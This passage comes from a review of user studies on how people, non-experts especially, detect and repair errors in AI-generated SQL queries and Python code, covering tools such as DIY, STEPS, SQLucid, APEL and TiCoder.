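Another option is to make the data smaller. An earlier version of I-Rex, which Miao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *I-Rex*, describe, compares a wrong query with a correct reference query and looks for a small set of rows on which their results differ. In their example, the task is to find drinkers who visit only bars that serve some beer they like. A student's query instead finds drinkers who visit only bars that serve nothing but beers they like. The full example has 20 rows, but five are enough to separate the queries:

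- Dan is a drinker.
- Dan visits JJ Pub.
- Dan likes Amstel.
- JJ Pub serves Amstel.
- JJ Pub serves Dixie.

The correct query returns Dan, but the student's query returns nobody because JJ Pub also serves Dixie, which Dan doesn't like in this data. Five rows are easy to check by eye. Unlike a teacher, the shop owner has no reference query to compare against, but could compare two candidate programs from an AI in a similar way. A small dataset can also leave out unusual features of the real data, such as the duplicate record in the range-hood ledger.

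### Data, a diagram or both

QueryVis (Leventidis, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) draws a diagram of a query's logic and shows no data. One example query finds drinkers whose set of favourite beers is unique. Its SQL uses the same table six times and NOT EXISTS five times. The diagram has a box for each use of the table, arrows for the reading order, and different borders for "there is no" and "for all". A query for films with a unique cast has a diagram of the same shape, so people can learn to recognise the pattern. Leventidis and colleagues argue that lists of example rows don't readily reveal this pattern.

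In a study, 42 online workers with significant SQL experience used the diagrams after a tutorial of two to three minutes. Participants worked out what queries meant about 20% faster from the diagrams than from SQL. They also made 21% fewer errors with the diagrams, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15).

A diagram can hide errors that depend on the data. A diagram of the shop's query would show orders joined to shipments by order number, which looks sensible, but not that order A has two parcels. Someone who looks only at the data can miss a logical error. If every bar served just one beer, the student's query about drinkers would return the same people as the correct one.

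Bakke and Karger (2016), in *Expressive Query Construction through Direct Manipulation of Nested Relational Results*, present SIEUFERD, a system that shows a query and its result in one table. The table's header shows the structure of the query, including its joins, filters and formulas. They argue that users have to keep looking back and forth when the query and the result are on different sides of the screen. In a controlled study, 14 spreadsheet users rated SIEUFERD 18 points higher than Microsoft Access on a usability questionnaire. Participants gave these ratings after doing tasks in both systems, and the ratings don't measure whether people would notice errors in somebody else's query. The compact header also hides some details. An icon shows that a column has a filter, but the user has to open the filter to see what it removes.

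### Values beside the code

Ordinary code already has an order of execution, so the main problem is choosing which values to display. With print statements, the programmer has to choose those values in advance and match the output to the code, then repeat both steps for each candidate program an AI offers. Live programming tools display variables' values beside the code as it runs and update them after each edit.

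Running unfinished code automatically can be dangerous if the code can delete files. *ShellVis* (2026) brings live programming to scripts that control a computer's operating system. Presumably because of this danger, it runs them in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can do little harm.

*Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether seeing live values helps people check AI-written Python. All 17 participants were programmers: six undergraduates, nine graduate students and two professional engineers. Eight could see live values, and the other nine had to run the code themselves and add print statements. Everyone did the same two tasks, with five AI suggestions and ten minutes per task.

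One task was to find the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a string, choosing the alphabetically first pair if there was a tie. None of the five suggestions was correct. In the string "agagtctc", for example, "ag" and "tc" both appear twice, so the answer should be "ag". A program that keeps the last of the tied pairs returns "tc". This looks plausible because "tc" is one of the most common pairs, but the program's table of counts shows the tie.

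Five of the eight participants with live values found the error by noticing equal counts. The other three found it by reading the code or trying their own test cases. Among those without live values, one wrote a program from scratch, three accepted a wrong suggestion, and only one of the remaining five found the error through intermediate values. Of the three who accepted a wrong suggestion, one never ran the code, and another relied partly on a false comment in it that ties were resolved alphabetically.

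The other task was to calculate statistics about dogs from a table with missing values, and two of the five suggestions were correct. Three participants without live values ran out of time before working out which suggestions to trust. In total, the group without live values had six failures and the group with them had none. But the six failures came from only five people, and the difference wasn't statistically significant in either task (p = 0.206 for both).

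Live values also reduced mental effort in the dog task, where participants with them spent a median of 14% of their time in the suggestion panel, compared with 30% for those without. Mental effort didn't fall in the letter-pair task. Ferdowsi and colleagues think this is because participants spent much of their effort on repairs, and live values do little to help someone who has no repair in mind.

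A non-expert could understand a table of letter pairs and counts without knowing Python. She would still have to find that table among the values beside every line and remember that ties matter. She would also need a test input in which pairs tie for most common, because the faulty program returns the right answer when one pair is clearly the most common.

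## Do intermediate results help people correct AI-written queries?

Habitat, I-Rex and DeSQL are for people who write SQL, but other research systems show intermediate results to people who asked a question in ordinary language and got a query from a text-to-SQL model. Users generally like seeing the result of each step and believe it helps them find errors. It's less clear whether they end up with correct queries more often. The developers of one system measured a large improvement over earlier tools, but a controlled comparison with 26 participants found almost no difference between stepwise results and plain editing.

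### DIY

Narechania, Fourney and colleagues (2021), in *DIY*, presented "Debug-It-Yourself", a technique for people who lack expertise in query languages. After a model has written and run a query, the user can check it in a sandbox that contains:

- A mapping between the question and the query. Words in the question have drop-down menus, and the user can pick a different column, value or operation for each.
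- A small sample of rows that are relevant to the question, which the user can edit.
- A stepwise explanation. DIY splits the query into shorter subqueries, describes each in ordinary language and shows its result on the sample.

When there are only a few rows, the user can work out the right answer by hand, as some of Gathani and colleagues' interviewees did with made-up data.

For the shop owner's question, "What were total sales?", DIY would presumably link "total" to SUM and "sales" to the amount column, both correctly. The error is the join to shipments. No word in the question corresponds to that join, so DIY may offer no menu for removing it. The owner could still find the error in an explanation step that shows the joined table, but only if the sample contains order A and both of its parcels.

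*Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (Ipeirotis and Zheng, 2025) reports that twelve people who tried DIY in an exploratory study checked queries by inspecting the steps and editing the sample data, but some struggled to follow the explanations of joins. *SQLucid* (Tian, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2024) reports that people were also confused when a query returned different results on the sample and the full database. This can happen because the sample leaves out some relevant rows. A shop owner might, for example, see a total of 150 on the sample and 300 on the full database.

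In *Building Interactive Text-to-SQL Systems*, Koops (2022) tested a simpler kind of mapping in a crowdsourced study. Half of the participants saw colours that linked the question to columns in the result. The colours improved performance only for queries that, unlike the shop's, listed several columns without calculating a total, count or other summary.

### Explanations that people can edit

DIY's menus can replace one part of a query with another, but they can't add or remove a step. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations*, built a system called STEPS in which the user changes the query by rewriting its explanation. It works like this:

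1. A text-to-SQL model writes a query. STEPS splits it into clauses and puts them in logical order, so that a join or filter comes before the final output.
2. Fixed rules translate each clause into an English sentence. No language model writes the explanation, so it can't include a step that the query doesn't contain.
3. The user edits a sentence, deletes it or adds a new one.
4. STEPS changes only the clauses that the user edited. It makes simple changes directly, such as replacing one column name with another. For anything more complicated, a small trained model translates the new sentence into SQL. In tests, this model produced the expected clause 90.6% of the time.
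5. STEPS reassembles the query and runs it again.

The explanation of the shop's query would read roughly "Merge data in table orders and table shipments", then "Return the sum of amount". The owner could replace the first sentence with "In table orders" and get the right total. But STEPS shows her only the sentences and the final result, so she'd have to suspect from the description alone that the merge was the problem.

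SQLucid, by the same group, adds the missing tables. When the user clicks on a step, SQLucid runs the query up to that point and shows the result, so the owner would see the five rows of the joined table. It uses the full database instead of a sample, to avoid the confusion that DIY caused. Hovering over a table or column name in the explanation highlights the data it refers to. The developers added both features after three people tried STEPS in a pilot study and had trouble understanding joins from words alone.

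Users can spot some errors by reading the explanation, without looking at intermediate results. In one of the developers' examples, a social scientist asks about flights in the first quarter of 2022, but one step of the explanation reads "Keep the records where month is January". She changes the step to cover January to March and adds another for the year, which the model had left out.

### How well people did with STEPS and SQLucid

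Tian and colleagues tested each system against their own version of DIY and against MISP, which asks the user about uncertain parts of the query. They had to measure DIY themselves because its original study reported no completion rates or times. Participants had ten minutes and eight tasks with each of the three tools. For each task, they read a description, typed their own question, and then checked and corrected the resulting query.

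The STEPS study had 24 participants: 10 who had never used or heard of SQL, 10 who knew the basics but had to look up details, and 4 who could write it fluently. The SQLucid study had 30 participants, all university students, with 15, 10 and 5 in the same categories.

| Study | Measure | MISP | DIY | Editable steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEPS | Tasks completed (of 8) | 3.0 | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| STEPS | Completed tasks that were correct | 57% | 68% | 86% |
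| SQLucid | Tasks completed (of 8) | 3.0 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| SQLucid | Completed tasks that were correct | 56% | 67% | 85% |

The results of the two studies are so similar that some or all of the 24 people in the earlier one may be among the 30 in the later one. Sessions lasted an average of 79 minutes in both studies, and in both a participant labelled P12 made nearly the same remark about learning SQL from the tool. Until somebody else repeats the comparison, it's safer to treat the two studies as one.

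In the SQLucid study, the model's first query was correct in about half of the tasks, so participants couldn't assume that every query was wrong. They left far fewer errors undetected with SQLucid, where 15% of the queries they submitted as finished were wrong, compared with 33% for DIY and 44% for MISP. These figures don't separate people who never suspected a query from people who fixed one error and missed another.

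Participants using SQLucid ended up with correct queries for about 5.6 of their eight assigned tasks, or 70%, which is much higher than the 43% for DIY. The first queries were correct for 48% of assigned tasks. Tian and colleagues describe SQLucid as raising accuracy from 48% to 85%, but the 85% is a share of completed tasks.

Knowing SQL made little difference:

| Participants in the SQLucid study | Correct tasks with MISP | Correct tasks with DIY | Correct tasks with SQLucid |
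|---|---|---|---|
| Never used SQL (15) | 1.6 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| Knew the basics (10) | 1.4 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Fluent (5) | 2.2 | 3.8 | 5.9 |

People who had never used SQL got more tasks right with SQLucid than fluent users did with DIY. This is probably the most encouraging result for non-experts. Tian and colleagues conclude that SQLucid narrows the gap between beginners and experts, but the gap was half a task with both tools. The tasks may have given experts little chance to use their skill. In the STEPS study, for instance, participants could read the SQL but not edit it.

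### How much of this is due to the intermediate results?

STEPS did as well as SQLucid without displaying any intermediate results. That suggests most of the improvement over DIY came from the editable explanations.

Tian and colleagues tested this more directly with eight new participants, four of whom had never used SQL. Each participant used four versions of SQLucid, all with editable explanations.

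| Version | Tasks completed (of 8) | Completed tasks that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Text explanation only | 4.9 | 81.6% |
| With highlighting | 5.5 | 83.1% |
| With intermediate results | 5.9 | 83.5% |
| With both | 6.4 | 84.3% |

Participants completed one more task in ten minutes when they could see intermediate results, but the share they got right rose by only two percentage points. There were only eight participants, and the standard deviation of their accuracy was 8 to 16 points depending on the version, so the two-point rise could easily be chance. A small benefit could also have gone undetected in a study this small.

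Intermediate results seem to have had a larger effect on confidence. Participants felt more confident with the additional features, and one said of the text-only version that the answer might be correct, but "I question my understanding and do not trust it". Participants in the larger SQLucid study did use the intermediate results, displaying them 3.5 times per task. Greater confidence is useful when a query is correct but harmful when it's wrong, and the researchers didn't report confidence separately for correct and incorrect answers.

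Speed helps somewhat, because someone who checks each step faster can check more steps before losing patience. But the shop owner has one question and no ten-minute limit, and she needs to know whether 300 is right.

### Ning and colleagues' comparison

Ning and colleagues compared different kinds of help under the same conditions. Their 26 participants were aged 20 to 30 and came from the campus community of a private university in the American Midwest. Nine were novices, who had never used SQL or had seen it without learning the syntax. Ten had taken an introductory database course or understood the syntax, and seven were experienced.

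Each participant had 45 minutes to repair as many AI-written queries as possible, and completed 22 on average. For each query, a program randomly chose one of four conditions:

- Direct editing. The participant could look at the query's result and edit the SQL, with no other help.
- Stepwise results. A reimplementation of DIY explained the query in steps, ran each step and offered drop-down menus.
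- A diagram. SQLVis drew the query's tables and columns and the connections between them.
- A dialogue. MISP asked questions and tried to correct the query from the answers.

Participants could still edit the SQL by hand when they had a tool.

| Condition | Correct repairs | Mean time for a correct repair | Participants who ranked it most useful | Participants who ranked it least useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
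| Direct editing | 55% | 110 s | 7 | 6 |
| Stepwise results | 56% | 111 s | 13 | 0 |
| Diagram | 60% | 116 s | 5 | 4 |
| Dialogue | 53% | 129 s | 1 | 16 |

The differences in accuracy (p = 0.82) and time (p = 0.52) were well within what chance would produce. Stepwise results didn't clearly help with joins either, where the intermediate table ought to be most informative. Participants repaired 44% of queries with join errors when they had stepwise results and 40% when they had only direct editing. On easy queries, the tools seem to have slowed people down. A correct repair took an average of 32 seconds with direct editing and 56 seconds with stepwise results.

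Stepwise results didn't lead to more correct repairs, but half of the participants ranked them as the most useful, and nobody ranked them last. Novices used them in 86% of the tasks where they were available, compared with 53% for experienced users. One participant said that an empty result at one step showed that something was wrong with the query, and others found the short explanations easier to understand than the whole query. Both are useful to someone trying to follow what a query does.

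### What the comparison can't rule out

All of the queries in Ning and colleagues' study were wrong, so participants could not accept a correct query or raise a false alarm, and anyone who assumed that every query contained an error was always right. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about how well people notice errors. It also combines locating and repairing errors in one score.

The way the researchers counted tasks also weakens the comparison. When a participant had a tool but didn't use it, the researchers counted the task as direct editing. Participants ignored the stepwise results in about a quarter of the tasks where they were available, the diagram about as often, and the dialogue in 59%. If the four conditions came up equally often, participants had a tool available in slightly more than half of the tasks counted as direct editing. Experienced users were the most likely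 to ignore the stepwise results, and one of them said that most errors could be found at first glance. The tasks counted as direct editing therefore probably involved more skilled people and more obvious errors than the tasks where participants used a tool, which would make direct editing look better than it was. It would have been better to compare the conditions as the program had assigned them and report tool use separately.

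The study could also have missed a moderate benefit. With about 5.5 tasks per person in each condition, or 143 in total, the margin of error on a difference between two conditions would be roughly 12 percentage points, so stepwise results might have raised or lowered accuracy by ten points. The result is a reason to doubt large effects, but it doesn't show that there was no effect.

The most important gap for a report on non-experts is that Ning and colleagues don't give accuracy by level of training. Direct editing is a realistic alternative for someone who knows SQL, but it was much less realistic for the nine novices, whom stepwise results should help most. An average over all 26 participants could hide a benefit for novices if the tool only distracted the experienced users.

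The models are also old. The user study, which first appeared in *An Empirical Study of Model Errors and User Error Discovery and Repair* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), used queries from three models that answered 54%, 63% and 81% of the researchers' test questions correctly. The models' age may matter less than it seems, because Ning and colleagues later found a similar mix of error types in a system based on GPT-4. Repair has changed much more, since a current model can often fix a broken query if someone gives it a clear description of the task, as in Sullivan and colleagues' tests of GPT-5.4.

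### Why the results differ

The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. Ning and colleagues found no clear difference between DIY and direct editing, while Tian and colleagues found a large difference between SQLucid and DIY. Neither group compared SQLucid with direct editing, so the experienced users in Ning and colleagues' study might have done just as well without SQLucid. People who can't write SQL can't edit queries directly, so DIY is the fairer comparison for them.

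DIY probably did badly against SQLucid mainly because it was hard to repair queries with it. In Ning and colleagues' questionnaire, most participants said that DIY's stepwise results helped them find the faulty part of a query, but half said that the tool was no use for repairing it. Its menus could only replace one item with another, so participants had to write the SQL by hand if a query needed a new clause. One participant trusted neither their own edits nor the tool's suggestions.

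A simulation by Tian and colleagues shows how much the menus matter. They wrote a program that played the part of a perfect user, who knows the correct query and never misses an error. The text-to-SQL model in this test got 57.6% of its queries right. With DIY's menus, the simulated user raised that to 64.7%, which means that it repaired only about one in six of the wrong queries. With STEPS it reached 97.9%. Better intermediate results couldn't have helped the simulated DIY user at all, because it already knew where every error was and still had no way to fix most of them. (The simulated STEPS user had an unrealistic advantage, since the program derived its corrections from the right query. A real person has to find the words herself.)

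This makes the older results a poor guide to what intermediate results could do today. The shop owner can now describe an error to a chatbot instead of using a menu. If repair is now easy, her success depends mostly on noticing and locating the error, which stepwise results are meant to help with. It's a reasonable guess that intermediate results are more useful now than in Ning and colleagues' study, but none of these experiments tested it.

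Ning and colleagues also suggest that their result differed because they used harder errors than earlier studies had. This is plausible for DIY's original evaluation, but it doesn't explain SQLucid's success very well. Tian and colleagues' study of SQLucid drew its tasks from the same standard collection of text-to-SQL questions, Spider, and used queries from the same model, SmBoP. It also included Spider's "extra hard" questions, which Ning and colleagues left out. SQLucid's advantage over DIY was greatest on difficult tasks. Of the two easy tasks, participants got 1.62 right on average with SQLucid and 1.40 with DIY. Of the two extra hard tasks, they got 1.14 and 0.35.

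The share of queries that were already correct still matters. About half of the first queries in the SQLucid study were correct, whereas every query in Ning and colleagues' study needed repair. A clear explanation may help participants a lot in recognising a correct query and moving on. This benefit could not occur in Ning and colleagues' study.

The rival tools may also have been weaker than the originals. DIY's code wasn't public, so both groups rebuilt the tool from its published description. Tian and colleagues describe only the menus in their versions, so it's unclear how much of DIY's stepwise explanation they included. If it was missing, part of SQLucid's lead over DIY comes from having any explanation at all. Participants in the STEPS study also watched a six-minute tutorial for STEPS but only a two-minute one for DIY, because STEPS had more features.

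Yuan Tian, Tianyi Zhang and Toby Jia-Jun Li worked on both sides of this disagreement. They co-wrote Ning and colleagues' later paper and the papers on STEPS and SQLucid, and they designed SQLucid partly in response to the null result. The results are therefore unlikely to differ because one group misunderstood the other's tools. The overlap also means that independent researchers have yet to test SQLucid.

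### Quietly wrong queries

Ipeirotis and Zheng tested a commercial text-to-SQL tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o with 20 data professionals and graduate students who could all read SQL. Ten used the tool, and the other ten wrote queries by hand. Everyone had the same 12 tasks, with hints that named the relevant columns.

Participants with the tool took 31% less time per query but answered 46% of the tasks correctly, compared with 64% for those who wrote their own SQL (p = 0.08). Without one participant for whom the tool kept timing out, the figures are 50% and 64%. The first version of the paper, from November 2025, had reported higher accuracy with the tool. Ipeirotis and Zheng later found that they couldn't trace its accuracy figures to graded answers, so they regraded every query and published a revised version.

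Of the 65 wrong answers from participants with the tool, 34 came from queries that ran normally and returned a plausible result. In one task, participants had to find how many authors in a database of books are named Adam. Four of the ten participants submitted a query that searched for "Adam" anywhere in the name, which also matched people with the surname Adams. The query returned 39 instead of the correct answer, 21.

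The number 39 doesn't look wrong, but the query found 39 names before it counted them, and anyone can read that intermediate result. The list includes Abigail Adams and Douglas Adams. A person who has never seen SQL could notice that Douglas Adams isn't named Adam, at least if she scans the list with the question in mind. The four participants submitted 39, even though they could have displayed the names by changing a few words of the query.

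Participants' own impressions wouldn't have warned them of mistakes. Ipeirotis and Zheng had usable recordings of 11 participants thinking aloud. The four who used the tool got 57% of tasks right when they had said something positive while working, such as "looks good", and 38% when they hadn't, but with so few people the difference could be chance. The seven who wrote their own SQL got 65% right when they had said something positive and 67% when they hadn't. Confidence may have little to do with correctness, which is a reason to be careful with the confidence ratings for SQLucid.

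Ipeirotis and Zheng say that their data can't show whether people catch a query that runs without an error message but is wrong. They didn't record the tool's first version of each query, so they can't tell whether a participant accepted an error, corrected one or introduced one. Also, all their participants could read SQL. Sullivan and colleagues' 2026 study doesn't show whether people catch such queries either, because its participants knew from the start that the queries were broken.

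In *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues treat checking as a separate task for algorithms instead of people. The algorithms judge whether a query answers the question. An automatic checker could flag suspicious queries before a person sees them, but people might then be less likely to check the queries it doesn't flag.

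Ipeirotis and Zheng propose measuring how often people catch wrong queries that show no obvious sign of error. They would mix these queries with correct ones and count how many errors people notice before accepting the answer. The Adam question would suit a version for non-experts, in which half of the participants would see only the number and the other half would also see the list of names.

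## Can people identify the right query without reading it?

Habitat, I-Rex, DIY and SQLucid show a person what one query did and leave her to judge it. Another approach starts with several candidate queries for the same question and hides them from her. She sees the question, a tiny made-up database and a few possible answers, and picks the right answer for that database. Each candidate query returns one of those answers, so her choice is evidence about which query is right.

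*Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) introduces a system called APEL that works this way. Eleven students with no SQL experience used it on 240 questions. The queries APEL inferred from their pooled answers were right 75% of the time, compared with 59% for the model's own first choice. So people can help to choose between queries they can't read, although pooling contributed to this result, and someone checking a query alone has no other answers to pool.

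### Two students called Alice

One question in the paper asks for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A candidate query lists the first names of cat owners, lists the first names of dog owners, and returns the names on both lists. Even an expert could read that SQL and miss the flaw, and on most data the query returns the right names. Two students are enough to expose it:

| Student | Pet |
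|---|---|
| Alice Jones | Dog |
| Alice Smith | Cat |

Neither student has both pets, so the right answer is an empty result. The faulty query returns "Alice", because one Alice has a dog and the other has a cat. Someone who picks the empty result gives evidence against that query without seeing any of it. She can judge the right output very well for two rows, even if she doesn't know the right answer for the real database, which might have thousands of students.

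This method would suit a query that totals a shop's orders. Suppose the shop has one order for 100, shipped in two parcels, and one for 50, shipped in one. A query that joins orders to shipments before summing returns 250, and a query that sums the orders table returns 150. The owner can pick 150 without seeing either query.

Zhong and colleagues generated the candidates with Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. They sampled up to 4,000 queries per question and discarded those that didn't run. They then grouped queries that returned the same results on 1,000 random databases and kept the 16 largest groups. Each group counts as one candidate, and its share of the samples is its starting probability.

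### How an answer changes the odds

APEL could simply eliminate every candidate that disagrees with the person's answer. But people make mistakes, so it uses Bayes' rule to lower the probability of those candidates instead:

$$p(\text{query} \mid \text{answer}) \propto p(\text{query}) \times p(\text{answer} \mid \text{query is right})$$

The last term depends on how often people are right. During the study, APEL assumed that a person knows the answer 70% of the time and otherwise guesses at random.

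Suppose there are three candidates, X, Y and Z, with starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. On the first database, Y and Z return the same output and X returns a different one. Including "none of the above", the person has three options. She picks the right option with probability 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8, since a third of her guesses are correct, and picks each wrong option with probability 0.1.

She picks the output that Y and Z share. This multiplies X's probability by 0.1 and the other two by 0.8, which gives 0.05, 0.24 and 0.16. Dividing each by their total, 0.45, makes them probabilities again. On a second database, she picks the output that X and Y share.

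| Candidate | Start | After the first answer | After the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Y | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Z | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.06 |

Y is the only candidate that agrees with both answers, and it's now clearly the most probable. APEL stops early once a candidate's probability passes 0.9. Y is still below that, so she would get a third question, the most any one person got about a query. If that question separated Y from the other two candidates and she picked Y's output, Y would reach 0.96.

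Elimination would have settled on Y after two answers. If X was the right query and her first answer was a mistake, elimination would have ruled out X permanently. With probabilities, one correct answer to the same question from somebody else exactly cancels the mistake and restores the probabilities to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In the study, everyone who worked on a query began with the same database, so another person could easily correct a mistake this way.

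### Choosing the database

A database on which all the candidates agree is useless, because any answer leaves the probabilities where they were. APEL measures how useful a database is by its expected information gain, which is the average drop in entropy. Entropy is a measure of how uncertain the system still is about the right query:

$$H = -\sum_s p(s)\log_2 p(s) \qquad \text{expected gain} = H_{\text{before}} - \mathbb{E}[H_{\text{after}}]$$

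The average weights each answer the person might give by its probability. In the example, the entropy starts at 1.49 bits. If she picks X's output on the first database (probability 0.45), it falls to 0.61, because X was already the most likely candidate. If she picks the output that Y and Z share (0.45), it falls only to 1.37, because her answer is evidence against X. If she picks "none of the above" (0.1), it doesn't change. The expected gain is therefore about 0.45 bits. Starting with the second database would have an expected gain of only 0.30 bits, because it separates only Z, the least likely candidate, from the others. If people never made mistakes, the expected gain from the first database would be one bit.

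A database also has to be small enough for a person to work out the answer. APEL searches for one in four steps:

1. Generate many large random databases with the right tables and columns, and keep the one with the highest expected gain.
2. Delete 5% of its rows at random. If that lowers the expected gain, try a different 5%, up to 20 times, and keep the best attempt.
3. Continue deleting, then pick the most informative version with no more than 30 rows.
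4. Run the whole search three times and keep the best result, preferring fewer rows in a tie. Then hide any table or column that no candidate uses.

The result resembles the few rows that I-Rex uses to distinguish a student's query from the correct one, but APEL has no correct query for reference and compares up to 16 candidates at once.

Random data confused people, so Zhong and colleagues added preferences for realistic databases. APEL copies values from real data, tries to avoid errors such as placing the United States in Asia, and avoids repeating names that were unique in the original data. But avoiding repeated names can hide a difference between queries. If no two students share a first name, the two pet queries always return the same result. APEL drops these preferences if they leave no informative database, but it may keep them if another pair of candidate queries still returns different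 results.

In a simulation that treated Spider's original labels as correct and assumed a user who made no mistakes, asking at most three questions about APEL's small databases raised accuracy from 72% to 91%. The databases for each query had about ten rows in total. One question raised accuracy to 81% with one of these databases and to 86% with Spider's own sample databases, which had 33,295 rows on average. A question about a small database therefore provides slightly less information, but a person can actually answer it.

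The search took up to several minutes for one database. Zhong and colleagues prepared the databases for the 240 questions in advance, which took about 100 hours of processor time. Someone who had just typed a question couldn't have used that version.

### The study with 11 non-programmers

The 11 participants were university students who weren't studying computer science and had never used SQL. They watched a 12-minute video that explained the task and how tables refer to each other. The screen highlighted matching values across tables, and participants could merge related tables into one. They had four minutes per database and chose from up to six outputs or "none of the above".

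On average, 2.5 participants answered each of the 240 questions and each participant saw 1.84 databases per question, so APEL collected about 4.6 answers per question. The databases averaged eight rows. Participants picked the right output 72% of the time. Before combining the answers, Zhong and colleagues estimated each person's reliability and each subject area's difficulty from how much people agreed with each other and with Codex, without using the correct answers.

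| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extra hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's first choice | 78% | 65% | 43% | 36% | 59% |
| One random participant | 75% | 71% | 65% | 49% | 67% |
| All participants, pooled | 83% | 80% | 73% | 47% | 75% |
| Spider's original expert labels | 93% | 78% | 63% | 50% | 75% |
| Right query among the candidates | 91% | 91% | 92% | 69% | 88% |

The 67% for one random participant is the most relevant figure for somebody checking a query alone. It's eight points better than Codex, but only half the improvement from pooling participants' answers. Some of that difference may come from the method, since the one-person version eliminated candidates outright. On easy questions, one person's answers made the results slightly worse than Codex's own. The shop owner has one advantage over these students because she knows what she meant by her question, while they had to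 interpret questions somebody else had written.

Some mistakes had little to do with queries. One database required participants to add 170,115 and 50,456, and others required them to average eight nine-digit numbers. APEL measures effort by the number of rows, so it treats eight rows of long numbers as easy. Some databases contradicted common sense, for example by listing people whose ages didn't match their birthdays. The training video warned that people often overlook a small word, like the "no" in a question about battles with no ships lost in the English Channel. Some participants found the work boring and said they wouldn't do it again.

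### What the experts had missed

Spider's original labels came from people who knew SQL, and Zhong and colleagues corrected 61 of the 240. Many of the errors are about unusual rows that the expert probably didn't think of:

- Ties. For "Who is the youngest person?", the expert's query sorts people by age and returns the first. If two people are equally young, it leaves one out.
- Missing partners in a join. For the number of concerts each singer gave, the query joins singers to concerts, so a singer with no concerts disappears instead of appearing with a zero. The shop's query dropped an unshipped order in the same way.
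- Empty values. A column can contain blanks, and a query for its largest value should skip them.
- Text that doesn't match exactly. A count of countries with a republican government looks for "Republic" and misses "Federal Republic". (Ipeirotis and Zheng's participants made the opposite mistake when their search for Adam also found Adams.)
- Misread columns. One question asks which recording company was founded first. The table records when each orchestra was founded, so it can't answer the question, but the expert's query returns the company of the oldest orchestra.

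Most of these are easier to see in a few well-chosen rows than in the SQL. Anyone can say whether two 19-year-olds should both be on the list. The exception is the recording company. APEL had no option for "not enough information", and the problem was discovered because a participant reported it in a comment box.

Zhong and colleagues point out that Spider's labels favoured short, plausible queries because models were weak when the dataset was new. Nobody had shown the experts a database with a tie, so they weren't necessarily careless.

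### How far to trust the 75%

Two of the paper's authors made the new answer key by going through all 240 questions in APEL themselves. When their agreed answer differed from the output of Spider's query, and they thought theirs was strictly better, they corrected the label. The experts' 75% is the share of labels left unchanged, 179 of 240. Because the two authors worked in APEL, they could correct only errors that showed up in its databases, which the students also had a chance to catch. An error that never showed up would count as correct for everyone.

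The corrections appear reliable. Two authors had to agree, they kept the original label when a question was ambiguous, and Spider's corresponding author endorsed the changes. *GBV-SQL* (2025) later found a similar error rate, reporting 245 faulty entries (24%) in the full set of 1,034 questions from which the 240 came, compared with 25% in Zhong and colleagues' sample. The two audits used different categories, though, and may not have flagged the same questions. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) also found widespread errors in two other collections, BIRD and Spider 2.0. With this many errors in the expert labels, non-experts could match the experts' accuracy and still get many questions wrong.

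The bigger limit is that APEL can only choose from the candidates it has. For 12% of the questions, the right query wasn't among the 16, so no answer could have led to it. Suppose an AI offers the shop owner two candidates, one that has the faulty join and one that has the same join but sums only distinct amounts. In the made-up shop with orders for 100 and 50, they return 250 and 150. She correctly picks 150, and the system then gives a fairly high probability to a query that returns the wrong total when two orders have the same amount. If a third candidate had just summed the orders table, a database with two orders for 50 would have distinguished it from the query that sums distinct amounts.

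Codex is also long out of date. With a better model, people would have fewer errors to fix, and their own occasional mistakes could do harm. Bayes' rule gives some protection. With the error rates in the worked example, a single answer shifts the odds by a factor of eight, so a query that starts with a probability above 0.89 stays above one half even if the person contradicts it. But this works only if the starting probabilities are well calibrated. A model that misreads a question the same way in nearly every sample would give the wrong query a high starting probability, and APEL would have few alternatives to ask about.

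### Approving tests for ordinary code

The same idea works for code in other languages if a person can judge examples of what the code should do. In the same year as APEL, Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*, presented TiCoder, which has a model write several Python functions for a request along with some tests. Each test is an input with a proposed output, and the user says whether it should pass. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives an example in which the request is to find the shared elements of two lists:

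| Input lists | Proposed output | User's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3 | Yes |
| 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 | 2, 2 | No |

The "no" means the user wants each shared element once, so TiCoder removes the programs that keep duplicates. Users can answer both questions without knowing Python.

TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and prefers tests that split the candidates evenly. A test's score is the size of the smaller group divided by the size of the larger. If one candidate passes and two fail, the score is 1/2. If all three pass, the score is 0, even if the test is a good one, because the user's answer wouldn't narrow down the candidates. This is a simpler version of information gain that doesn't use probabilities or allow for mistakes.

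Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tested TiCoder with 15 people who knew Python. Most were PhD students, although Lahiri later described them as professional developers. Each participant did three short tasks, each with a different assistant. All three assistants started from the same five suggestions, only one of which was correct.

| Assistant | Tasks judged correctly |
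|---|---|
| Shows all five suggestions | 40% |
| First asks whether two tests should pass | 84% |
| First asks for the correct output of two tests | 64% |

Only the difference between 40% and 84% was statistically significant. Participants also reported less mental effort with both versions of TiCoder.

Supplying an output may be harder than approving one. In one task, the function should find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0, so the answer for the list 1, 2, 4, 6 is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output agreed with it, but half of those who had to supply the output said 3. Fakhoury and colleagues note that people might not have caught the mistake if TiCoder had proposed 3. APEL's format probably reduces this risk, because a person who sees both 0 and 3 has a reason to reread the question.

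If a user wrongly rejects a test that correct programs pass, TiCoder removes every correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore consider it essential to let users skip a test they're unsure about.

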